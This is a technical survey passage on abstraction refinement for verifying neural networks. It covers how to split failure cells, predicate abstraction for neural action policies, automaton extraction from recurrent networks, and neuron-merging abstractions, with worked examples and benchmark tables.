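A replay that refutes a path also identifies the failure cell, which the loop then has to split. There are usually many ways to split it, and the choice determines the shape of the new cells. When the states are real-valued, the choice can also determine whether the loop ever finishes.

### What a split has to achieve

Let c be the failure cell and c′ the next cell on the path. The reachable states of c are those a run can reach by following the path to c, so they form the last nonempty set Sᵢ of the replay. The bad states are those in c that f maps into c′. No state is both reachable and bad, since otherwise the path would have continued. Clarke and colleagues call the remaining states in c irrelevant. They require that no new cell contain both a reachable state and a bad one. Irrelevant states can go on either side of the cut.

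Sometimes the transition from c to c′ exists only because an enclosure is too loose. In that case c has no bad states to separate, and the remedy is a tighter enclosure or smaller cells.

A split that meets the requirement breaks the path at c, but a variant of the path may survive. If an unreached state in the cell before c leads to a bad state, the abstraction still has a transition into the new cell that holds the bad states. The next replay then fails one cell earlier, and the loop splits that cell too. With exact transitions and two-way splits, this can happen at most once for each cell on the path.

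The refinement loop can run forever even if every split permanently removes a spurious path. In the one-dimensional example from the first section, the failure cell is (1, 3], the reachable states are (1, 1.4] and the bad states are those above 2.733. Suppose the loop always cuts at the upper edge of the reachable states, which is 1.4 at first. Runs then continue to (1.4, 1.6], which shares a cell with the bad states, so the next cut is at 1.6. Further cuts follow at 1.7, 1.75 and so on, approaching the resting point at 1.8 without reaching it. Cutting at the lower edge of the bad states has the same problem, with cuts at 2.733, 2.556, 2.437 and so on, approaching the other resting point at 2.2. In both cases, each cut removes one spurious path and leaves a longer one. A single cut anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2 would end the loop, because the network maps no state between 1 and the cut to a point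 above the cut. The midpoint used in the first section, 2.067, lies in this range.

### Finding the coarsest split is NP-hard

A coarse split adds few cells, which keeps the next round of model checking small. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest valid split is NP-hard. Their proof concerns finite systems in which the abstraction groups the values of each variable (or small cluster of variables) separately. A cell combines one group per variable, so dividing a group cuts all the way across the cell. In their example, a failure cell with two variables of three values each can be validly split into either six cells or four.

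With two variables, the failure cell forms a matrix with a row for each value of the first variable and a column for each value of the second. Each entry is 0 for a reachable state, 1 for a bad state or x for an irrelevant one. Two columns can share a group unless some row has a 0 in one and a 1 in the other. Without irrelevant states, only identical columns can share a group, so finding the coarsest split takes polynomial time. But an x is compatible with both 0 and 1, so a column may be compatible with two others that are incompatible with each other, and one has to choose which to merge it with. Finding the fewest groups is then as hard as dividing a graph into the fewest cliques (sets of vertices that are all connected to each other), which is NP-complete. Clarke and colleagues add that even a good polynomial-time approximation is highly unlikely.

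The difficulty comes from the restriction on the cells' shape. If cells could be arbitrary sets, one could put all the bad states in one cell and everything else in another. The theorem also does not apply directly to cells of real-valued states, because these are usually unbroken intervals, whereas the four-cell split in the example puts 7 and 9 in one cell and 8 in another.

Clarke and colleagues avoid the hard problem by treating irrelevant states as bad and computing the coarsest split that meets this stricter requirement. The heuristic worked well in their experiments, and the loop must still end on a finite system. In the one-dimensional example, though, it produces the endless sequence of cuts that starts at 1.4.

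### Four rules for placing the cut

Methods for continuous states need a rule that produces cells they can compute with. The table compares four such rules. A polytope, such as a box, is a region bounded by flat faces.

| Rule | Cost of finding the cut | Shape of the new cells | Are reachable and bad states certain to be separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the longest side | Almost none | Boxes | No |
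| Cut midway between reachable and bad states | Computing or enclosing both sets | Boxes or polytopes | Only if one flat cut can separate them |
| Compute the weakest precondition through the network | Exponential in the number of undecided ReLUs, in the worst case | One or more polytopes, and what remains of the cell | Yes |
| Cut where a ReLU switches | Bounds on each unit's input | Polytopes, for units in the first layer | No |

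Halving uses the counterexample only to choose which cell to cut. It may take many splits, but it eventually succeeds if the reachable and bad states are some distance apart, because a cell whose diameter is smaller than that distance cannot contain both.

The midway rule uses what the replay has found. If the two groups occupy separate ranges of some coordinate, the cut can go halfway between the ranges, and the new cells are boxes. Otherwise the cut may have to be oblique. Two closed, bounded convex sets that do not meet always have a flat cut between them, and one can place it halfway along the shortest line that joins them. But a ReLU network can bend a convex set into a nonconvex one, and then a single flat cut may not be enough. (Some work on recurrent networks fits the cut to sampled states with a support vector machine.)

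The weakest precondition of a condition on the next state is the set of all current states from which that condition will hold. Substituting the update formula into the condition gives this set. For example, if the next value of x is 0.5x + 0.9, then "x > 3 after the step" becomes "0.5x + 0.9 > 3 now". For a ReLU network, the precondition can consist of exponentially many polytopes, the same difficulty that arose for backward search in the previous section. The resulting cut is exact but does not guarantee progress, as the sequence starting at 2.733 shows.

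Cutting a cell where a ReLU switches tightens loose enclosures. A unit that was undecided in the old cell is decided in each new one, so its triangular enclosure shrinks to a line. Once every unit is decided, the network is linear on the cell, and one can compute the cell's image exactly. But the reachable and bad states may both lie in a region where the network is already linear. No switching boundary there can separate them, so the loop needs another rule for choosing the cut.

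### When an axis-parallel cut fails

A network with a two-dimensional state shows how much the direction of a cut can matter:

f(x, y) = (0.5 ReLU(x + y) + 4 ReLU(x + y − 1.1), 0.5 ReLU(x + y)).

The starting states have x and y at least 0 and x + y at most 1. Any state with x above 1 is unsafe. If x + y is at most 1.1, the network replaces both coordinates with their average, which leaves the sum unchanged. If the sum is above 1.1, the second unit pushes x upwards.

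The first abstraction has one cell Q for the unit square and one cell U for the unsafe states. Since the next x exceeds 1 exactly when x + y exceeds 1.2, Q has a transition to U. The checker returns the path Q, U, but replaying the path shows that it is spurious. Q is the failure cell, the reachable states are the starting states, and the bad states are those in the corner of Q where x + y exceeds 1.2.

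No vertical cut can separate the two groups, because the piece on the right always contains both the starting state (1, 0) and the bad state (1, 1). A horizontal cut fails in the same way, with (0, 1) in place of (1, 0). The oblique cut x + y = 1.1 separates them. It also completes the proof, because every state in the lower piece stays there and the upper piece contains no starting state.

Enough axis-parallel cuts would also work. A regular grid (counting each boundary as part of the lower cell) needs at least five intervals per axis to separate the starting states from the bad ones, and with five, a longer spurious path still remains. The smallest regular grid that proves safety has 11 intervals per axis, or 121 cells instead of two.

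In this example, the midway rule and the switching rule both produce the oblique cut, because the second unit happens to switch exactly halfway between the two groups. But oblique cells take more computation afterwards. The lower piece still has points with x = 1 and points with y = 1, so an interval calculation that bounds the coordinates separately gives an upper bound of 2 on x + y. The verifier has to carry the constraint x + y ≤ 1.1 through the network, for instance with a linear program.

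### A complete loop around a neural policy

In their 2023 study, Vinzent and colleagues ran the whole loop on known dynamics with a neural policy. A state consists of bounded integers, such as the positions of blocks. An action can have several outcomes, each with a guard (a linear condition under which it can occur) and a linear formula for the next state. The policy is a ReLU network with one output per action, and picks the action with the highest output.

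Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann introduced the abstraction in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022). It has a transition from one cell to another under an action only if the first cell contains a state where the guard holds, the update leads into the second cell and the policy picks that action. Marabou, an SMT solver specialized for neural networks, searches for such a state, called a witness. The loop starts with no predicates, so every state is in the same cell.

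#### Two sources of spuriousness

Suppose a run following a spurious path reaches a cell at state s, but fails to take the next transition the path requires. The transition may not exist, because the required action is impossible in s or leads somewhere else. Or the transition may exist, but the policy picks a different action in s, even though it picks the required one at the witness w in the same cell.

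The tool first uses Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, to check for missing transitions, ignoring the policy. If no run can take the next action on the path, the tool adds the violated guard as a predicate, together with its weakest preconditions at every earlier step. The abstraction can then track along the whole path whether the guard will hold, which deals with the surviving variants described above. These preconditions are easy to compute because the updates are known linear formulas. In a learned dynamics model, the update is the network, so computing them would be exponential in the worst case.

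If the transitions are all possible, the tool runs the policy on the states that Z3 found. At the first state s where the policy chooses a different action from the one on the path, the tool has to separate s from states where the policy would choose the path's action. The ideal predicate would follow the policy's decision boundary, but Vinzent and colleagues left that to future work and tested two simpler methods.

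Concretization exclusion separates s from every other state by adding the predicates v ≤ s(v) − 1 and v ≥ s(v) + 1 for each variable v. Witness splitting only separates s from w. It adds one predicate for each variable in which the two differ, with the cut right next to the witness. Suppose the policy turns right when x is at least 4 and left otherwise, and the path requires a right turn. If s has x = 2 and w has x = 7, the new predicate is "x < 7". The cell below 7 still contains states where the policy turns right, so the solver may next return a witness with x = 5, and then one with x = 4. After the cut at "x < 4", the policy only turns left in the cell below it. The new predicates cut parallel to the axes, but the tool also adds their weakest preconditions, which can be oblique.

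The tool tests only one run to avoid a global SMT query over all the steps, so it may reject a path that another run could follow. It still reaches a correct verdict because the state space is finite and each refinement separates the rejected run's starting state from at least one other candidate's.

#### Benchmarks and results

The benchmarks come from AI planning. In Blocksworld, the policy moves four, six or eight blocks, and a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. In the 8-puzzle, certain tile positions are unsafe. In both, a move can fail and raise the cost of moving that piece, and only some policies take these costs into account. The verifier checks every possible outcome, whatever its probability. In Transport, a truck delivers packages across a bridge with limited capacity.

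The loop proved 14 of the 27 policies safe, and nuXmv proved none. The six unsafe policies allow a direct comparison of running times, with the loop using witness splitting.

| Unsafe policy (neurons per hidden layer) | Steps to the unsafe state | Refinement loop | Fastest nuXmv method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, ignoring costs (16) | 2 | 280.5 s | 16.5 s |
| 8 blocks, using costs (16) | 2 | 169.2 s | 7.8 s |
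| 8-puzzle, using costs (16) | 4 | 8,039.2 s | 811.4 s |
| Transport (16) | 1 | 1.3 s | 245.7 s |
| Transport (32) | 1 | 63.7 s | 1,500.1 s |
| Transport (64) | 1 | 1.4 s | 15.7 s |

Several of nuXmv's methods also refine abstractions, but they treat the network as an ordinary but very complicated guard. nuXmv's explicit predicate abstraction finished on none of the 27 policies, and its implicit version finished on one. Refinement alone therefore does not explain the loop's 14 proofs. The loop's advantage probably came from keeping the network out of most queries and using a specialized solver for the rest.

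The fastest proof, for four blocks and 16 neurons per layer, took 8.6 seconds and needed 10 rounds and 19 predicates. The slowest, for the 8-puzzle and 64 neurons per layer, took 11.7 hours and needed 66 rounds and 128 predicates. Over all 14 proofs, 81 of 329 rounds dealt with the policy's decisions and the rest with missing transitions. In Transport, 25 of 29 rounds dealt with the policy's decisions. One Transport policy needed 22 rounds for a single-step counterexample, presumably because the tool kept testing the wrong starting state.

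Witness splitting settled three more policies than concretization exclusion, although exclusion was faster on 11 of the easier ones. Search order mattered more than the choice between the two methods. The tool first explores the cells whose predicates agree most with those of the unsafe states, and stops at the first unsafe path. Without this heuristic, it settled seven fewer policies.

### Better predicates, and actions that are impossible

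Witness splitting cuts along every variable in which s and w differ, even if the policy ignores most of them. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (2023), Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to cut only along the variables that affect the policy's decision. Their method moves the witness's values towards those of s, uses Marabou to find which variables can change without changing the decision, and splits along the others. They also tried three places for the cut: at the witness, halfway to s, and at an estimate of the decision boundary.

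They tested seven combinations on 18 of the earlier policies, with ten random seeds each, and at least one combination settled 16 of them. The variants that select relevant variables this way had the best average time on seven policies, and those that cut along every variable had the best on five. A simpler rule, which cuts only along the variable to which the network's outputs are most sensitive, was best on three, and random choice was best on one. On nine policies, even random choice was within the same order of magnitude as the best. Cutting at the witness was somewhat better overall than cutting halfway.

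Selecting variables reduced the number of predicates added for each policy decision, but the loop needed more rounds. On the largest 8-puzzle network, the average number of rounds rose from 58 to 83, while the final number of predicates barely changed, from 116 to 114. The researchers call the results inconclusive and suspect that the benchmarks are too small to show a difference. Running times also varied widely between seeds, so a single run is weak evidence of which rule is better.

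*Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) addressed a weakness in the definition of safety. In the earlier studies, a run ended if the policy picked an action that was impossible in the current state, so a policy could count as safe because it got stuck. In practice, developers often use an applicability filter, which restricts the choice to possible actions. At least one of the 14 policies proved safe in 2023, an 8-puzzle policy with 32 neurons per layer, is unsafe with the filter. The 2024 paper also ends a run once it reaches the goal, but that can only remove unsafe runs, so it can't explain the changed verdict.

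The filter makes each solver query harder. To show that the policy picks one action over another, the solver must now show that the first has a higher output or that the second is impossible. If the second action has k possible outcomes, each with m conditions in its guard, a direct translation lists m^k ways for all of them to be impossible. Vinzent and Hoffmann instead write a separate constraint for each outcome, which leaves k constraints with m + 1 options each, and remove options that the cell already rules out. With these and other improvements, the time for the smallest Blocksworld policy fell from 8,550 seconds to 17, compared with 5 seconds without the filter. With the filter, the tool settled four fewer Blocksworld policies but three more 8-puzzle policies than without it.

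Another option is to use a policy whose decisions are easier to separate. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) applied the same abstraction to policies made of decision trees, again with known dynamics. Each branch of a tree compares one variable with a constant, so the policy's decisions change only across axis-parallel boundaries, which box-shaped predicates can match exactly. The tree policies were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify than the neural policies they imitate, and they performed about as well. The abstraction needed no change for the one benchmark with real-valued states, in which a robot must not drive into a wall, but the 2023 termination proof assumes a finite state space and so does not cover it. A safety proof for the trees does not apply to the neural policy they imitate.

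## What happened when the loop was run on recurrent networks?

The policies in the previous section controlled systems with known equations. In a recurrent network, the learned update rule defines all of the dynamics. Researchers have run a close variant of the refinement loop on such networks since 2018.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers called its hidden state. The update is a function g that maps the hidden state h and the next symbol x to a new hidden state g(h, x). This is a learned dynamics model, with the hidden state as the state and the symbol in place of an action. Every symbol is possible at every step, and all runs start from one fixed hidden state h₀. The hidden state has no physical meaning, unlike the position of a cart.

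An acceptor is a recurrent network with an extra function that labels each hidden state "accept" or "reject", so the network accepts or rejects every word (finite sequence of symbols). A deterministic finite automaton does the same with finitely many states and one transition per state and symbol. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, covers both with one definition, in which the set of states can be finite or consist of real-valued vectors. Researchers usually ask which automaton, if any, accepts the same words as a given network. An exact match would also settle safety questions, because a model checker could search the automaton for a path to a forbidden state.

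### An automaton and a partition, explored together

Earlier extraction methods fixed the cells in advance, either with a grid or by clustering hidden states, and could not correct a partition that was too coarse. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) added this correction in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. Their method maintains two finite models of the network: an abstraction built from cells of hidden states, and an automaton that Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns from the network's classifications of individual words.

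L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given word is accepted, which takes one run of the network. L* records the answers in a table with a row for each beginning of a word and a column for each ending, and treats beginnings with identical rows as the same state. Once the table defines a complete automaton, L* submits it in an equivalence query, which checks whether the automaton classifies every word correctly and, if not, returns a word that it misclassifies. Equivalence queries are the harder of the two to answer, and Weiss and colleagues use the abstraction to answer them approximately.

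They explore the abstraction and the automaton in parallel, starting from h₀ and the automaton's initial state. For each new cell, the program takes the hidden state with which it first arrived there, applies g once for every symbol, and notes which cells the results fall into. It also notes which automaton state corresponds to each cell. Two kinds of conflict can arise:

- The network and the automaton give different verdicts on a word the program has just traced. The automaton is wrong, and L* receives the word as a counterexample.
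- Two words u and v lead to the same cell but to different automaton states. L* always proposes the smallest automaton consistent with its table, so some ending s makes the automaton accept one of us and vs and reject the other. The program runs both words through the network. If the automaton is wrong about either, L* receives that word. If it is right about both, the cell has merged hidden states that behave differently, and the program splits it.

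A disputed word has only one run, so a single pass through the network gives a definite answer. L* receives only real counterexamples, and a split happens only when two concrete words require it.

The one-dimensional network f from the first section can serve as an acceptor. Its alphabet has one letter, a, which applies f once. The hidden state starts at 2.25, and the network accepts as long as the state is at most 3. Each letter multiplies the state's distance from 2.2 by 1.5, so the state is about 2.77 after six letters and 3.05 after seven. The network therefore accepts words of up to six letters and rejects all longer ones.

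The abstraction starts as one accepting cell with a transition to itself. L* finds that the empty word and "a" are both accepted and proposes an automaton with a single accepting state. The two models agree, but both are wrong. To guard against this, Weiss and colleagues supply one accepted and one rejected word at the start and check every proposed automaton against them. Given the rejected word "aaaaaaa", L* arrives at the correct automaton, which has eight states and counts letters up to seven. The words "" and "a" now lead to different automaton states but still share a cell. Adding six more letters to each gives one accepted word and one rejected word, and the network classifies both as the automaton does. The cell is therefore too coarse, and the program has to split it to separate 2.25 from 2.275. If each split is halfway between the conflicting states, seven splits give the abstraction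 eight cells, and the two models agree again, this time correctly.

### Splitting a space with hundreds of dimensions

A split has to separate the new hidden state h from the states H that reached the same cell earlier without conflict. Weiss and colleagues train a support-vector machine to do this, a classifier that places the boundary as far as possible from both groups. The version they chose allows curved boundaries. The region around h becomes a new cell and the rest of the old cell stays together, so each split adds one cell, however many dimensions the hidden state has. If the classifier fails to separate h from all of H, later conflicts can trigger further splits.

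The first split is more aggressive because a very coarse partition tends to agree with a small, wrong automaton. The program finds the dimensions in which h differs most from the mean of H and cuts each one halfway between the two values. Weiss and colleagues found that 7 to 10 dimensions usually worked and used 10 in their experiments, which gives up to 1,024 cells.

### Small automata, found quickly

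The networks were GRUs and LSTMs, two common designs of the time, which use gates to control how much of the old state to keep. All classified their training words perfectly. The simplest test used the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of languages over the symbols 0 and 1, such as "all words without 000". Their automata have at most five states. The method recovered and accepted the right automaton for all seven in under 2 seconds each.

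The next test used 54 networks trained on randomly generated languages, with automata of 5 or 10 states. The loop converged on exactly the intended language within the 30-second limit in 36 cases. Many of the other runs timed out with an automaton that agreed with the network on more than 99 per cent of test words, including words of 1,000 symbols.

For comparison, Weiss and colleagues ran a grid method from 1996 that cuts every dimension of the hidden state in two, which gives even their smallest networks 2^50 possible cells. After 1,000 seconds the method had not finished on any network, and its partial automata often had over 60,000 states. These automata covered almost no words of length 1,000, although they were usually right about the words they did cover.

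Balanced parentheses are a harder case because no finite automaton can recognize them to unlimited depth. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on words of letters and parentheses nested up to 11 deep, and gave each extraction 400 seconds. L* learned one more level of nesting from nearly every counterexample. With the refinement method, the automata were correct to depth 8 for both networks. When equivalence queries were answered by testing random words instead, L* reached depth 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM. Random sampling took 32.6 seconds to find its second counterexample for the GRU, while the refinement method found most of its counterexamples in under 10 seconds each. One of these was an unbalanced word that the GRU accepted, even though it had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training words correctly.

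### Large automata, and runs that did not finish

The method worked poorly whenever a network had learned something more complicated than the intended language. Weiss and colleagues report that for some networks the loop ran for a long time and produced automata with more than 30,000 states, so they added limits on time and size. The table shows three networks that had scored 100 per cent on both training and test sets, but none of their extractions converged within 400 seconds.

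| Intended language | Word wrongly accepted by the network | Last automaton | Its agreement with the network on the training words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with the digits 1 to 5 in order | aca11 | 118 states | 100% |
| Simple lists in the JSON data format | [S, | 441 states | 100% |
| Simple email addresses | 25.net | 134 states | Close to random |

In the first row, L* proposed the automaton for the intended language after 9.5 seconds. The exploration took another 85 seconds to find "aca11", which lacks the digits 2 to 5. With a one-minute time limit, the result would have looked like a success.

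For the email network, L* proposed the 134-state automaton after 178 seconds, and the run timed out during the next refinement. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent this network. The counterexamples were still useful because they exposed errors, such as the network accepting "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexamples beyond the one supplied at the start.

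### Why agreement is not a proof

The loop accepts the automaton when the exploration ends without a conflict. But the abstraction it relies on is not sound, because the program computes each cell's successors from a single hidden state.

For example, suppose that in the one-letter network one cell contains all states up to 3 and another all states above 3, so that no cell mixes accepted and rejected states. A sound abstraction must include a transition from the first cell to the second, because f maps 2.8 to 3.1. The program samples only 2.25, which f maps to 2.275, and records a transition from the first cell to itself. The one-state automaton then passes the exploration even though the network rejects every word of seven or more letters. The supplied words catch this error but cannot catch every error of this kind.

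In the experiments, the loop converged on a two-state automaton for one of the 54 networks, although that network was trained on a language that needs five states. Average agreement across the group of three networks that included this one fell to about 93 per cent. Weiss and colleagues state that convergence does not guarantee equivalence, and they leave such a guarantee to future work.

A sound abstraction would require an enclosure of g over each whole cell. The curved boundaries from the support-vector machine make that difficult, and the gates of GRUs and LSTMs are smooth functions, so the exact ReLU encoding from the second section does not apply to them. For some networks, there may also be no correct automaton to find. In the extended version of *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples* (2022), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav point out that some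 recurrent networks can count, while a finite automaton can count only up to a fixed limit.

### Simpler splits and black-box tests

Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, kept the loop but replaced the support-vector machine with a version of the midway rule from the previous section, a flat cut halfway between the conflicting hidden states h₁ and h₂:

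(h₂ − h₁) · (x − (h₁ + h₂)/2) = 0.

The flat cut needs no training and always separates the two states. The test networks were small, with 16 hidden units, and covered the Tomita grammars and 20 other regular languages. With a 10-second limit, the extracted automaton matched the network on the test words for 25 of 27 LSTMs and 23 of 27 GRUs. Flat cuts were significantly faster than the support-vector machine, although many runs of both versions used the full 10 seconds. Starting from clusters of hidden states saved some splits but no time overall.

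One LSTM failure came from a language in which the fifth symbol from the end must be 1. The smallest automaton for this language has 32 states because it has to track the last five symbols. After 10 seconds, L* had built 28 states and the partition had only 17 cells. The automaton agreed with the network on 68 per cent of words.

The successes again cover only tested words. The test set contained all words up to a fixed length (15 for languages with two symbols), and the equivalence check searches words from the same set. The program also stops after ten splits in a row without a counterexample, or when its search reaches words more than five symbols longer than the last counterexample. Wickramasinghe and colleagues note that equivalence between a recurrent network and an automaton is undecidable in general, which fits with the fact that idealized recurrent networks can simulate a Turing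 machine.

Other researchers have dropped the partition and treat the network as a black box. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues answer equivalence queries with conformance testing, which derives test words from the proposed automaton. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that the classic W-method produces a finite set of tests that proves equivalence if the tested system has no more states than the automaton. There is usually no such bound for a recurrent network with real-valued states. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) also used a learning algorithm that needs one round for each state of the final automaton, so they could stop early when a network's behaviour did not fit any finite automaton.

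*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) replaces an equivalence check that searched a recurrent network's hidden states with random tests. For the i-th proposed automaton, the method draws

n = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random inputs. An automaton that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs passes all n tests with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than δ/2^i. Summed over all rounds, the chance of ever accepting such an automaton is below δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first automaton needs 369 tests and the tenth needs 993. This is a real guarantee, and it holds for any neural acceptor. But it limits only how often errors occur under the chosen distribution, and deeply nested parentheses are exactly the sort of input that random sampling rarely produces.

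Another approach starts with many states and merges them. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, recovered faithful automata for all the Tomita grammars this way. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) gives each input sequence its own state, then merges sequences whose hidden states have become indistinguishable.

### Recurrent policies in a known environment

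In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) studied a neural policy in an environment with known dynamics. The environment is a finite partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with known probabilities, and the policy receives observations rather than the underlying state. The policy is a recurrent network, which stores information about past observations in its hidden state.

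Carr and colleagues insert a small network that compresses the hidden state into B values, each −1, 0 or 1. This divides the hidden states into at most 3^B cells, which become the memory nodes of a finite controller. They take the controller's transitions from simulated runs. Combining the controller with the environment gives a finite Markov chain, from which a probabilistic model checker computes the controller's exact probability of success.

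If the result falls short, the counterexample is a set of critical pairs, each made up of a memory node and an environment state. The program measures how random the controller's choices are at these pairs. High average randomness suggests that the network has seen too little training data there, so the program retrains it on runs that start from the critical states. If the choices are wrong but not very random, the program increases B to allow more memory. (One overview passage in the paper reverses this rule, but the detailed description and the example are consistent with it.) In the example, three states look identical, and a controller with one memory node always goes up and reaches the goal with probability 1/3. This choice is not random, so the program adds memory. A controller with two nodes can alternate between up and down, and meets the target of 0.9.

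Unlike the refinement loop, the program never replays the counterexample on the original network to check whether it is spurious. This check is unnecessary because the finite controller replaces the network. The guarantee covers the controller in the modelled environment, so it holds even though the controller imitates the network imperfectly.

The method handled a navigation problem with 160,000 states in about 2.3 hours, using a controller with nine memory nodes that succeeded with probability 0.98. Conventional solvers ran out of memory on much smaller problems, but they solved the smallest maze in less than a second, while this method took 80 seconds. Carr and colleagues describe their controllers as within 2 per cent of the optimum, but in their own results the cost was 9 and 10 per cent higher than a conventional solver's on two mid-sized problems. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model)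 POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this line of work and also fits finite controllers to a recurrent policy's decisions on sampled runs.

### State-space models and transformers

State-space models are newer sequence models that also carry a fixed-size state from one symbol to the next, so the loop could in principle apply to them directly. Recent work has mostly gone in the other direction, from automata to networks. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) shows how to write any deterministic finite automaton exactly as a state-space model. Each automaton state becomes a vector orthogonal to the others, and each symbol becomes a matrix that maps every state's vector to its successor's. One cell per vector would then be an exact abstraction, because runs never reach any other point. Ordinary training does not guarantee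 this structure. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) uses automata to initialize the model before training.

A transformer fits the scheme less well because it attends to all the previous symbols and so has no state of fixed size, but its internal activations can still be divided into cells. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states and grouped the activations at one layer into four clusters. He then compared the transitions between clusters with the true ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

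| How clearly the symbols reveal the hidden state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easiest case, the clusters recovered the transitions well, but clusters from an untrained network did almost as well. The input and architecture already provided the structure, so finding it was not evidence that the transformer had learned it. Training made a clear difference only in the middle case. In the hardest case, the clusters were no better than shuffled labels, although the transformer's predictions were close to optimal. The number of clusters stayed at four throughout, so the experiment does not show whether splitting them would have helped.

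## Can the network be simplified and refined instead of its states?

The refinement loop described so far groups the states and leaves the network unchanged. In research on neural network verification, "abstraction refinement" often means that the verifier replaces the network with a smaller one and keeps the real-valued inputs. A counterexample is then a single input instead of a path through cells, and refinement enlarges the smaller network instead of splitting a cell.

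### Merging neurons

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) built such a loop in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*. It checks whether the single output of a ReLU network N can exceed a threshold c. Many other properties fit this form once one adds a few neurons. The smaller network N̄ must satisfy

N̄(x) ≥ N(x)

for every permitted input x. If N̄ never exceeds c, then neither does N.

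Merging neurons safely requires knowing whether raising a neuron's value raises or lowers the output. In an ordinary network it can do both, through different connections. The method therefore first replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies. The copies have the same incoming connections but divide the outgoing ones, so that each copy pushes the output in only one direction and has outgoing weights of only one sign. The expanded network computes exactly the same function as the original.

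Two neurons of the same class in the same layer can then merge. If raising their values raises the output, the merged neuron gets the larger of their two weights on each incoming connection, the larger bias, and the sum of their outgoing weights. If raising their values lowers the output, it gets the smaller incoming weights and bias instead. The rule requires nonnegative incoming values. ReLU layers always produce these, and one can shift bounded network inputs to make them nonnegative too.

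The network from the first section, f(x) = 0.5 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2) + 0.9, has two units that both raise the output. Their incoming weights are both 1, their biases are 0 and −2, and their outgoing weights are 0.5 and 1. Merging them gives

f̄(x) = 1.5 ReLU(x) + 0.9.

On the cell A = [0, 1], f̄ is at most 2.4, so one unit is enough to prove that no state in A moves above 3 in one step. On B₁ = (1, 2.067], the merged network is too coarse. There, f̄(2) = 3.9 but f(2) = 1.9, so x = 2 is a spurious counterexample. Refinement splits the merged unit and restores f, which is at most 2.0 on B₁.

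### Why this loop always ends

The method merges neurons only at the start and afterwards only splits merged neurons. The expanded network has finitely many neurons, so finitely many splits restore it completely. The restored network computes the same function as the original, so any counterexample found at that point is real. For instance, the ACAS Xu networks from the second section have 300 hidden neurons, which become at most 1,200 after the expansion. The loop therefore needs fewer than 1,200 splits, provided that the solver finishes each query.

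Unlike the guarantee for splitting cells, this one holds for real-valued inputs, because the loop refines a finite set of neurons. But the loop can still be slow, since its last query may involve a network up to four times the size of the original. As Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, repeated refinement can take longer than verifying the original network directly.

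### Which neuron should be restored?

A good split greatly lowers the merged network's output on the spurious input. Elboher and colleagues run both networks on that input and compare each original neuron with the merged neuron that replaced it. For each incoming connection, they multiply the difference in weight by the difference in the neurons' values, then restore the neuron with the largest product.

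Restoring one neuron may not remove the counterexample. In one of their examples, three neurons have incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3), so the merged neuron has weights (4, −1). On the input (1, 0), the original neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, while the merged neuron has value 4. The largest products are 9, 0 and 4, so the method restores the first neuron. Now suppose that each neuron has an outgoing weight of 1 and that the output must not exceed 8. The true output is 7, but the merged network gives 12. The first restoration lowers this to 9, which is still too high, and a second lowers it to 7.

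In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) restore neurons until the counterexample is gone, and only then call the solver again. Their tool, NARv, needs at most two copies of each neuron instead of four. It can also freeze a neuron by replacing it with a constant. The constant is the neuron's upper bound over the permitted inputs if raising the neuron's value raises the output, and its lower bound otherwise. Undoing abstraction steps in an arbitrary order could produce a network that no longer over-approximates the original, so NARv records which steps depend on which and undoes a step only if no remaining step depends on it.

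Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) compared three rules for restoring removed neurons in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*. Their tool removes a neuron by approximating it with a weighted sum of other neurons in its layer, fitted to sample inputs. The smaller network does not over-approximate the original, so a safety proof for the smaller network does not apply to the original without a separate error bound. A counterexample here is an image that the two networks label differently. The table shows the results for image classifiers reduced to half their size, with 1,000 counterexamples for each network.

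| Rule | Neuron restored first | Neurons restored per counterexample | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-guided | The one that differs most from its replacement | Most | Under 1 s |
| Gradient-guided | As above, but also taking the network's gradient into account | Fewer | 1 s |
| Look-ahead | The one that helps most when each is tried in turn | Fewest (median 1 to 2) | 4 s |

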